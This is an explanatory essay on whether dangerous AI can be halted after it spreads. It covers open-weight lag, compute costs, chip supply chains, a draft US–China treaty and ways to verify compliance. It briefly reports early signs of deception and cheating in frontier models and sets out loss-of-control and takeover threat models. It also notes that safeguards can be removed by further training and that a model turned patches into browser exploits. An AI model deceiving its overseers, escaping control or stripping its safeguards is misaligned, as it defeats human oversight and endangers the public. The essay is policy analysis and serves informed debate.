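# Can dangerous AI still be stopped once it has spread, and how do advocates try to convince the public of the risk?

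## What does it mean to stop dangerous AI, and why does timing matter so much?

The AI now in wide use is software that people train rather than write rule by rule. Proposals to stop dangerous AI aim to prevent some of this software from being built, or to keep certain people or groups from getting it. They range from a permanent international ban to a modest slowdown at the leading companies. All of them face two difficulties. AI spreads, so each year there may be less left for a ban to prevent. And the worst harm that advocates fear has not happened, so they have little to show people who doubt it. How serious these difficulties are depends on what one wants to stop, which in turn depends on how the technology works.

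### Training, weights and compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of a very large number of simple processing units connected in layers. Each connection has a strength, which is a number called a weight. During training, a program feeds the network examples such as text, pictures or sound, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights have values that let the network translate, draw or write programs. The finished model is, in effect, a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can run the model and can also change its behavior by training it further.

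Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey written with guidance from more than a hundred experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The largest stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months.

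Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) collected estimates, some of them from a leak, for GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year. By these estimates, training took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while about 128 Nvidia A100 chips, each performing about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could run the model at a satisfactory speed. The same chips would have needed more than sixteen years to train it. A group that could never have trained such a model could therefore run one comfortably if it obtained the weights.

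### Which dangers advocates have in mind

One danger is misuse by people. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It is hard to assess how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold novices back.

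The other danger is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this. The fear is about superintelligence, AI that is better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Aguirre argues that companies compete to make more capable systems, that each generation of AI helps make the next by writing code, designing chips and training other models, and that no known limit on computation would stop this progress near the human level. Once one system works as well as human experts, many copies of it, running fast and sharing what they find, would outperform whole human institutions. Aguirre concludes that people could almost certainly not control such a system, and that whether things then went well or badly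 would no longer be up to them.

In a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Nate Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The book argues that superintelligent AI could kill all humans within the lifetimes of people now living, and that the United States, China and other countries should join to stop it. The title is meant literally, but the LessWrong essay *Book Review* explains that the claim is limited to superintelligence built under something like present conditions, with something close to current techniques.

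Both versions depend most on the step from "very capable" to "beyond control", which is also the step least supported by experience. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for risks from future capabilities consists of modeling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

Misuse and superintelligence have to be stopped in different ways. Models that already exist can be misused, and a single copy in the wrong hands may be enough to cause harm. Nobody has yet built superintelligence, so there are no copies to track down, but one developer succeeding would be enough to create the danger.

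### Three meanings of "widely available"

A capability may be widely available because many people use it through a company's service, hold the weights of a model that has it, or could train such a model themselves. The company can shut off access only in the first case.

ChatGPT is a service whose model runs on computers that OpenAI controls or rents. Users send it questions and receive answers. By early 2026, at least 700 million people a week were using the leading AI systems, most of them without ever having a copy of a model. OpenAI can filter requests, turn a customer away, or end everyone's access at once by shutting the service down.

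The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its DeepSeek-R1 model in January 2025, so anyone could download it. If DeepSeek closed tomorrow, every downloaded copy would still work. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall such open-weight models and that users can run them where nobody monitors what they do. The models' safeguards also offer little protection because, as Aguirre points out, they can be removed through further training by anyone with full access to the weights. Theft of a closed model's weights would have the same effect, though fewer people would have copies at first.

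The ability to train models also spreads through methods, most clearly through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek used R1's answers in this way to refine another of its models, reportedly for about $10,000, excluding the cost of the student's original training. Other researchers have refined highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Developers need only the teacher's answers, not its weights, so they can copy some of the abilities of even a closed service. The method has no owner who could withdraw it. However, distillation needs a teacher to copy, so it helps followers catch up but does not by itself advance the frontier, which matters for any halt.

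### Four aims that are easy to confuse

A ban on superintelligence would forbid AI beyond some level of capability and leave today's systems in use. Aguirre proposes an indefinite cap on the compute used to train any one network and a limit on how fast it may run, and argues that people can get nearly all the benefits they want from systems below the cap. Yudkowsky and Soares go further on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It. They ask for limits on advanced chips and also for a ban on research, because further breakthroughs might make superintelligence effectively impossible to prevent. Even they do not think a monitoring regime can last forever.

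A pause would stop the development of more capable frontier models (the most capable that exist at a given time) for a fixed period or until some condition is met. The condition matters because a pause becomes a ban if it is never met. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) describes halting whole categories of work until strong confidence in their safety is possible, and admits that this might mean a permanent end to some systems.

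Pacing would slow the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Grace's examples are a general fall in funding and a shift of money and people from riskier projects to other work. Grace also says pacing can look pointless because people treat a temporary delay as no delay at all, even if it would last two years, and treat a rule as worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects.

Recalling dangerous AI would mean withdrawing models that already exist. If people use a model through a company's service, the company or its government can withdraw it with a single decision. Recalling an open-weight model would require finding and deleting every copy, on private machines in many countries.

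The objection that AI has already spread too far to stop is nearly decisive against recalling released systems. It is much weaker against a ban on superintelligence, because nobody can download a system that does not exist. The spread of the ability to train AI does count against a ban, though, because more parties would have to comply. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which does not propose a halt, warns against expecting absolute control over all AI development, because the ability spreads to small actors that a state can hardly see. It considers governing the frontier more achievable. People who disagree about whether to stop AI can therefore agree that control is still possible at the frontier.

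### The Collingridge dilemma

The timing problem is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what later writers call the dilemma of control. He wrote that early on, when people can still control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

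The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes two obstacles to controlling a technology. A young technology is still changing, and its effects become clear only after people have built it into products and arranged their lives around it. By then, companies and users with a stake in keeping it resist restrictions. Cars are the standard example, since countries put millions of polluting ones on the road before they began to clean them up.

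The dilemma does not always hold. According to the same article, industrial countries have controlled many technological risks rather well since 1980. They succeeded where a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as with known pollutants. They also succeeded with nuclear power and aviation, where the dangers were hard to calculate but competent organizations ran the systems and engineers could build in several layers of safety. Control was harder where the technology was diffuse and poorly defined, or where the harm worked by a new mechanism. AI seems to me to span both groups, since frontier training in a few large data centers somewhat resembles running a nuclear plant, while open-weight models on private computers have almost nothing in common with one.

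Controls that caught up late have worked only because no sudden collapse or irreversible change came first, which the article explicitly makes a condition of success. That condition may hold for many misuses of AI, but by definition it fails for the loss of control that Aguirre describes, because nobody would be left in a position to write a better rule.

Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early risk entrenching measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that when a technology spreads fast and its harms cascade, late intervention may no longer have any effect, even though it is better informed.

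A halt is easiest while few companies can train frontier models, but that is also when the public has seen the least harm and is hardest for advocates to persuade. A warning shot, a limited incident that shows a larger danger before it arrives, might change minds, but by then many developers may already have the capability behind it. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, governments may have only months to act before anyone can download an open-weight model that has it too.

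The dilemma is somewhat easier to handle with AI because models arrive in generations, and the behavior of one generation is evidence about the next. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report, told Transformer (2026), a publication on AI policy, that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that early signs of deception and cheating had since appeared in some frontier models. Such signs make it easier to argue that the larger danger is real, but they don't prove that it will come. A skeptic can accept them all and still reject a ban.

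Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can correct later, by keeping several options open and avoiding dependence on any single technology. By that standard, publishing a model's weights is a poor choice, and offering the model as a service is a better one. Aguirre defends a ban on similar grounds, because humanity could still build superhuman systems later if it judged them safe, but very probably could not go back after building them. Opponents could reply that bans can also become entrenched.

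### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these problems together for AI in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an April 2000 essay for the magazine *Wired*. Joy (2000) warned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and expected computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030. He thought these technologies differed from the bomb because their products could copy themselves and small groups could build them from knowledge alone. He rejected escape into space and defensive shields as solutions and called for "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

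Joy argued for haste because "ideas can't be put back in a box", and people who waited until the last moment to do the right thing might lose the chance. He took hope from the American decision to give up biological weapons, which the United States made because it recognized that they took enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily. The weights of a frontier model are also hard to create and easy to copy. Joy also foresaw that checking compliance would be harder than with nuclear arms, because companies would develop the new technologies for sale and would want to protect their secrets.

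Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied within the year in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that the developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. Grace later disputed that they were inevitable, arguing that societies have slowed or forgone many valuable technologies out of caution.

So far, training a frontier model has required some of the largest computing facilities in the world, contrary to Joy's forecast that the dangerous technologies would not need large facilities. This helps the case for a halt, and Yudkowsky and Soares base their proposal on it. In *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?*, they say governments could close the big data centers and cut off the supply of the most advanced chips, which only a few manufacturers make,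 while leaving ordinary laptops alone. They add that this was already harder, costlier and more dangerous in 2025 than it would have been in 2020, or even in 2023.

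## How quickly does a dangerous capability spread from its first developer?

A halt gets harder with time partly because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Training a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Later developers can therefore reach a dangerous capability for less money than the first one spent, and several shortcuts also let them avoid paying for most of the training.

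### Better methods and cheaper chips

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the falling cost to better algorithms and cheaper hardware. In image recognition, the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Together these rates cut costs about 3.6-fold a year, which fits the ImageNet prices well. There are fewer measurements for language models, but the trend looks similar. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported matching it for a tenth of the price.

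Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for some capability to a third each year, and that its first developer spent $100 million on the training run. After *t* years the same result costs 100/3ᵗ million dollars, or about $3.7 million after three years and $400,000 after five. If chips also get cheaper at the rate above, the figures fall to about $1.3 million and $70,000. A mid-sized firm could then afford the run after three years and a small research group after five, though only a handful of companies could afford it at first. If the first run had cost $500 million, better methods alone would bring it down to the same prices only about a year and a half later.

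These calculations cover only compute. Training a large model is also a difficult engineering problem, and Pilz and colleagues stress that a group with enough chips but without skilled researchers may still fail. The calculations also assume a threefold rate, which could rise or fall.

### Why large investors get there first

Falling costs help rich developers as well as poor ones. Pilz and colleagues treat a model's performance as a function of the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, which in turn depends on the money spent on training compute. Cheaper chips provide more operations per dollar, and better methods produce more performance from the same number of operations, so the same spending yields a better model each year.

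As a result, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys higher performance each year, so the largest investors reach levels nobody has reached before, which they call the performance effect.

At first, no developer can afford to train a model with a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help. As methods and chips improve, the largest company trains one, followed by a medium-sized company and eventually an individual. By then the largest company has moved on to capabilities that the others lack. Its lead may even grow, because the largest companies have raised their spending faster than anyone else. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, more than twenty times as much as GPT-3.

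This sequence gives governments advance warning. A dangerous capability that needs a lot of compute should appear first at a few companies that officials can identify, some time before it reaches people nobody supervises. Pilz and colleagues want governments to require developers to test for such capabilities and share what they find. Officials could then use the time to make society more resilient or, where defense looks hopeless, to restrict the capability's spread.

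The notice is not guaranteed, however. A developer may overlook a dangerous ability in its own model, and some abilities may become apparent only after the public has access. Specialized models may also come from outside the large companies. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A laboratory that no regulator of frontier models is watching could therefore build a biological tool with dangerous uses.

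The leading developers' advantage does not protect anyone by itself. A model that can help design a pathogen is just as dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere. The better model helps only if defenders can use it, and Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may greatly favor the attacker.

### Shortcuts past the training bill

The simplest version of the model assumes that all developers learn of better methods at the same time and that each can use only AI systems it has trained, but neither assumption is true in practice.

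New methods used to spread quickly through published research. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues report that methods from the leading companies now spread mostly through employees who change jobs, through leaks, and through rivals who discover them independently. This slows the companies behind them, some of which still publish their methods. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released a technical report with the weights of its Kimi K3 model, according to TechInformed. The leading companies can read such reports while keeping their own methods secret.

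Distillation gets around this secrecy because it needs only the stronger model's answers. Anthropic has reported several times that it traced such copying to Chinese laboratories, and The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of it. How much distillation helps is unclear. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an essay by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), attributes some of the Chinese gains to distillation but notes that followers also have an easier task because the leaders have already shown which directions work. Distillation may also transfer some skills better than others. Kimi K3 is strong at ordinary programming but much weaker at exploiting software flaws, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation. A model that refuses to write attack code produces none for other models to train on. If this explanation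 is right, companies whose models refuse such requests also slow the spread of the skill.

Theft could spread a dangerous capability faster than any other route. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves of model weights. A thief pays for neither research nor training and could have a model before its developer announces it, so cost trends can't predict how much warning there would be. But a government that stole a valuable model would have good reason to keep it to itself.

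Releasing the weights has the widest effect. In the worked example above, a group with $1 million must wait more than four years for better methods to bring the training run within its budget. If a well-funded company trains a comparable model sooner and publishes the weights, the group can have the capability that day. The general public's wait for a capability therefore depends mostly on how far the best company willing to publish its weights lags behind the frontier.

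### Measuring the lag

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the world's best models. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and identified the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. In October 2025, it had found an average lag of three months for the period since January 2023.

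Epoch's test for catching up is lenient. Epoch recalculates the scores repeatedly to allow for chance, and an open-weight model passes if it beats the older model in as few as 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag for 2026 rose to six months. The average difference in ability was eight points on the index, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

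The choice of tests matters even more, because developers can tune their models more easily to public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, than to private ones. A separate 2026 analysis used nine public and eight private benchmarks to measure how long open-weight models took to match each score first reached by a closed model. The lag was 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. By this measure, the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

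The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and hosting errors can lower the scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) avoids this problem. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, downloaded the Chinese model's weights, ran them on its own servers and reproduced some of the developer's published scores as a check. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. It scored 75% on a well-known public programming test, against 81% for GPT-5.5, and 42% against 78% on a programming test that CAISI had never published. The wider gap on the unpublished test fits the pattern of the private benchmarks, though some of it may arise because strong models have little room left to improve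 on the public test.

For a government worried about misuse, the lag on a particular dangerous skill matters more than the average lag. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models on hacking. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI's tests through most of 2025 had shown lags of 6 to 10 months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had only a few such simulations, none with defenders.

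It is unclear whether this gap is still closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, reports a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 in hacking in October 2026, and about 7 months for open-weight models on a visual reasoning test in September. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their figures can't be combined to show a trend.

A model half a year behind can still be dangerous. Epoch also had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned those fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

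### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was by far the largest open-weight model yet, and its results revived the claim that Chinese developers had caught up. On the index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier. Making the same comparison with a preliminary score on Epoch's index, scaling01 found a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The Artificial Analysis index gives much more weight than Epoch's to short programming tasks and the use of software tools, and K3 is very good at both.

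K3's hacking skills lagged further. A joint assessment by two government institutes, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found K3 significantly below the newest closed models. Another test is less reassuring about how quickly such skills spread. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, describes a set of long attack scenarios on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models solved the first of them in early 2026, and K3 did so a few months later. Irregular adds that the best closed models remain much more reliable over long operations.

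Three months later, on October 23, 2026, Moonshot offered the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as a service, and it had published the weights by November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts it in the class of models with about three trillion weights. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both at 53. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier before. The lag in other skills is probably longer than these scores suggest, because the same index rated K3 more favorably than other tests did.

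### From a data center to a home computer

Few people could run K3 at home. Even with a common form of compression that stores each weight in about half a byte, the model would fill the memory of nearly fifty top gaming cards. Users can rent servers instead at modest cost. AISI estimated that one attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $1 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with $85 with older Claude models. But a rental provider has a record of its customers and can cut them off.

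A model that runs on a single machine at home removes even that check. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared frontier models with open-weight models small enough to fit on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. It fitted a trend line to each group's scores and measured the average time gap between the lines. The small models were 6 to 7 months behind on three of the four measures and about 12 months behind on the fourth, which ranks models by users' preferences. Epoch cautions that developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The finding is also more than a year old, and the largest frontier models may have pulled further ahead since.

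### Why the true gap is larger

All these measurements compare open-weight models with closed models that outsiders can test. Companies also have models they haven't released, and when a company's best model is among them, the measured lead is too short. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The four-month average leaves it out because it then had no official score on Epoch's index. As scaling01 also points out, American companies spend longer on safety testing before release, which may hide another month of their lead.

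The usual figures are also backward-looking, because they measure how long ago the frontier was where open-weight models are today. A government that learns of a new danger needs to know how long followers will take to reach today's frontier, which may be much longer after a sudden advance. In July 2026, scaling01 extended the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai and estimated that each would match the overall ability of Mythos Preview in late December. That would be almost nine months after Mythos Preview was announced, nearly twice K3's backward-looking lag. The plausible range was about 6.6 to 12.5 months, and the estimate assumes that past trends continue. AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in hacking ability it had seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

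While a model is still internal to a company, a longer lead over other developers gives governments more time to prepare only if the company tells them what it has. This is why Pilz and colleagues emphasize sharing information. A secret lead of several months may leave the public no better prepared than no lead at all.

### What cannot be undone after a release

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the control it would keep by offering the model only as a service. AISI points out that the developer can never regain this control, so it can't repair the model's safeguards when someone finds a weakness. AISI concludes that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Kimi K3's license allows people to use, modify and redistribute the model, with extra conditions for some larger businesses.

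Testing can also underestimate what an open-weight model can do. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models it examined, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. If someone later discovers that a published model can do something dangerous, nobody can take it back from people who have already downloaded it. As chips get cheaper, more people can afford to run the same model each year.

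A developer can still control what it puts into the model before release. Moonshot says it cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Leaving out knowledge is more promising than teaching a model to refuse, but others can train the model further on material they choose.

The permanence of open weights is also part of their appeal. A hospital or researcher can run such a model privately and rely on it, because no company can change it or take it away. Open weights can also help defenders. Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can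 stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

For most models, the benefits of releasing the weights may well be worth the risk, but someone has to make that judgment before the release. Moonshot planned to release K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of some closed frontier models, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open ones.

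## What could still be stopped, and how would anyone check?

Published models can't be recalled, so people who think a halt is still possible focus on future models. Training one takes a very large number of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments that controlled these chips could therefore stop further training while people kept using existing models.

Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia chip that cost about $30,000 in 2025. That year, Epoch AI calculated that the largest training run in 2027 could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if trends held. A developer could hardly buy, power and cool that many chips without other governments noticing. But a halt also has to prevent smaller runs, because better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability. The success of a halt therefore depends largely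 on how small a cluster governments could find and inspect.

### The chip supply chain

Most steps in making an AI chip depend on only one to three major suppliers, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process that most AI chips use. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data fast enough to keep it busy. Other plants package the processor with its memory, test it and build it into servers.

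In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) counted fewer than 20 plants that make the leading AI chips. They think governments could probably prevent secret production for years by tracking critical equipment such as ASML's machines.

China is the main exception because it is building its own supply chain. Its biggest constraint is currently memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. But Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand.

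### Where the computing power is

The largest AI data centers use as much electricity as a city such as San Diego, which averages about 800 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, as the biggest site on November 6, at about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 followed at 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Most of the sites Epoch tracks are in the United States.

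Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100 chips and 170 megawatts of power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data center by this measure, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By these figures, Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same computing, which makes a site of this kind easier to spot.

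Epoch AI finds large data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements, but it can't count the chips inside, so it estimates their computing power. On December 5, 2026, its *AI data centers updates* (2026) put VNET's Bayin Ulanqab site in China at the equivalent of 108,000 Nvidia H100 chips, down from 123,000 before two revisions that week. Small sites are a bigger gap, because Epoch looks mainly for data centers that will reach about 100 megawatts. It warns that the smaller ones it misses may together use a significant amount of power.

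An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the largest known sites, but it would still need a way to find the rest.

### A draft agreement

The paper by Scher and colleagues contains a complete draft treaty that would stop the growth of AI capabilities well before superintelligence. They describe the treaty's numbers as best guesses that would need further study. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

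The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, where each would hold a veto. Both have to take part because, by the paper's estimate, an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Other countries would have an incentive to join because only members could own large clusters or readily buy AI chips. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. A technical body would coordinate the checks and adjust the limits, subject to a veto by either country.

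The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only methods from an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The cap is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. People could keep running those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

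Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and list all such clusters and bring them under inspection. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster that small would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The limit protects less well against further training of existing models, because 16 undeclared chips running at the same speed would reach the 10²³ cap on such training in about ten weeks.

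Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would need the consent of the whole Council to sell chipmaking equipment, even to each other. The Council could also limit how many chips the world makes each year, so no country could stockpile them and then race ahead.

The draft also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored facilities, and improvements in AI chips or their manufacture. Nobody could fund, teach or publish work that the technical body prohibited outright. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue as long as it did not advance general abilities. To check compliance, the United States and China could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

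Each country would also use its own intelligence services, and members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If credible evidence pointed to a secret site, the Council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China, the two countries whose cheating would matter most, could each block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to draw its own conclusions about the suspected site.

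A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities in any country that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country had signed. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues state this explicitly because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement. The threat is credible against a small state, but carrying it out against the United States or China would risk a war between nuclear powers.

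### Finding the chips

The simplest way to locate chips is to count them in person. Owners register their chips, inspectors check a random sample by serial number, and cameras and guarded exits show whether any chips leave. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that governments could have most of this in place within a year. Governments would have to let foreign inspectors into valuable data centers, and the method would still miss undeclared chips.

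Satellites can search for undeclared sites by looking for large buildings, power lines and waste heat, but they can't reliably tell AI data centers from other data centers. Scher and Thiergart thought such a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues thought intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000. They were unsure about 1,000 and expected the search to become quite difficult below 100. For sites between the 16-chip limit and 100 chips, each country would depend largely on the other's police, tax records and informers.

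Chips could also report where they are. A chip answers signals from servers in known places, and the delay in its reply shows the farthest away it could be. Owners would not need visits from inspectors. However, each chip must hold a secret key that identifies it, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method is two to four years away. In 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on chips secure enough for remote control, and still expected the work to take two to five years.

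### Telling what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a cluster, they need to know whether it is training a new model or running an old one. This is hard because both activities consist of the same basic arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart also assume the cheater is a state willing to spend billions of dollars to deceive the inspectors.

Among the methods that need no new chips, Scher and Thiergart find limits on the connections between chips especially promising. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. Each group could run a model but could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical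 access and cameras but would not have to see any code, and Scher and Thiergart thought the method could be ready in under a year. The method fails if developers learn to train over slow links, and it may also prevent legitimate uses that move a lot of data, such as video.

Measuring a data center's power use from outside is less intrusive but easier to defeat. A state could disguise its training as ordinary use by running it 20% slower, a delay it could easily tolerate. The measurements become more reliable if inspectors may read the code once, record the pattern of power use while an approved program runs, and later look for departures from it.

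A verifier can learn much more by repeating part of a training run. The operator keeps a full record of the run, including the data, settings and intermediate weights, and the verifier reruns short segments to see whether the results match. This could confirm almost anything about a declared run, but it needs a data center that both governments trust not to leak secrets. The estimate for readiness was one to five years.

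Reruns can't reveal work that the operator left out of the record, so inspectors would also have to add up the verified hours of all the chips and show that too few unverified hours remain for a forbidden run. Even that sum can mislead, because training programs often repeat calculations to save memory. A run declared at 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵, and an operator could hide forbidden work in the difference.

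A more ambitious idea is to seal each AI chip in a box with a second, secure processor that watches or limits what the chip does. The box destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers might develop a version for existing chips in one to two years, then produce and install it in about another year. The difficulty is that each government would suspect the other of building in a secret way around the controls.

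Inspectors could test what a model can do instead of counting operations. A protected area on the chip can show that the tested model is the one the developer uses, without exposing the model's weights. But current chips may not withstand an attack by a determined state, and testers still don't know how to bring out everything a model can do.

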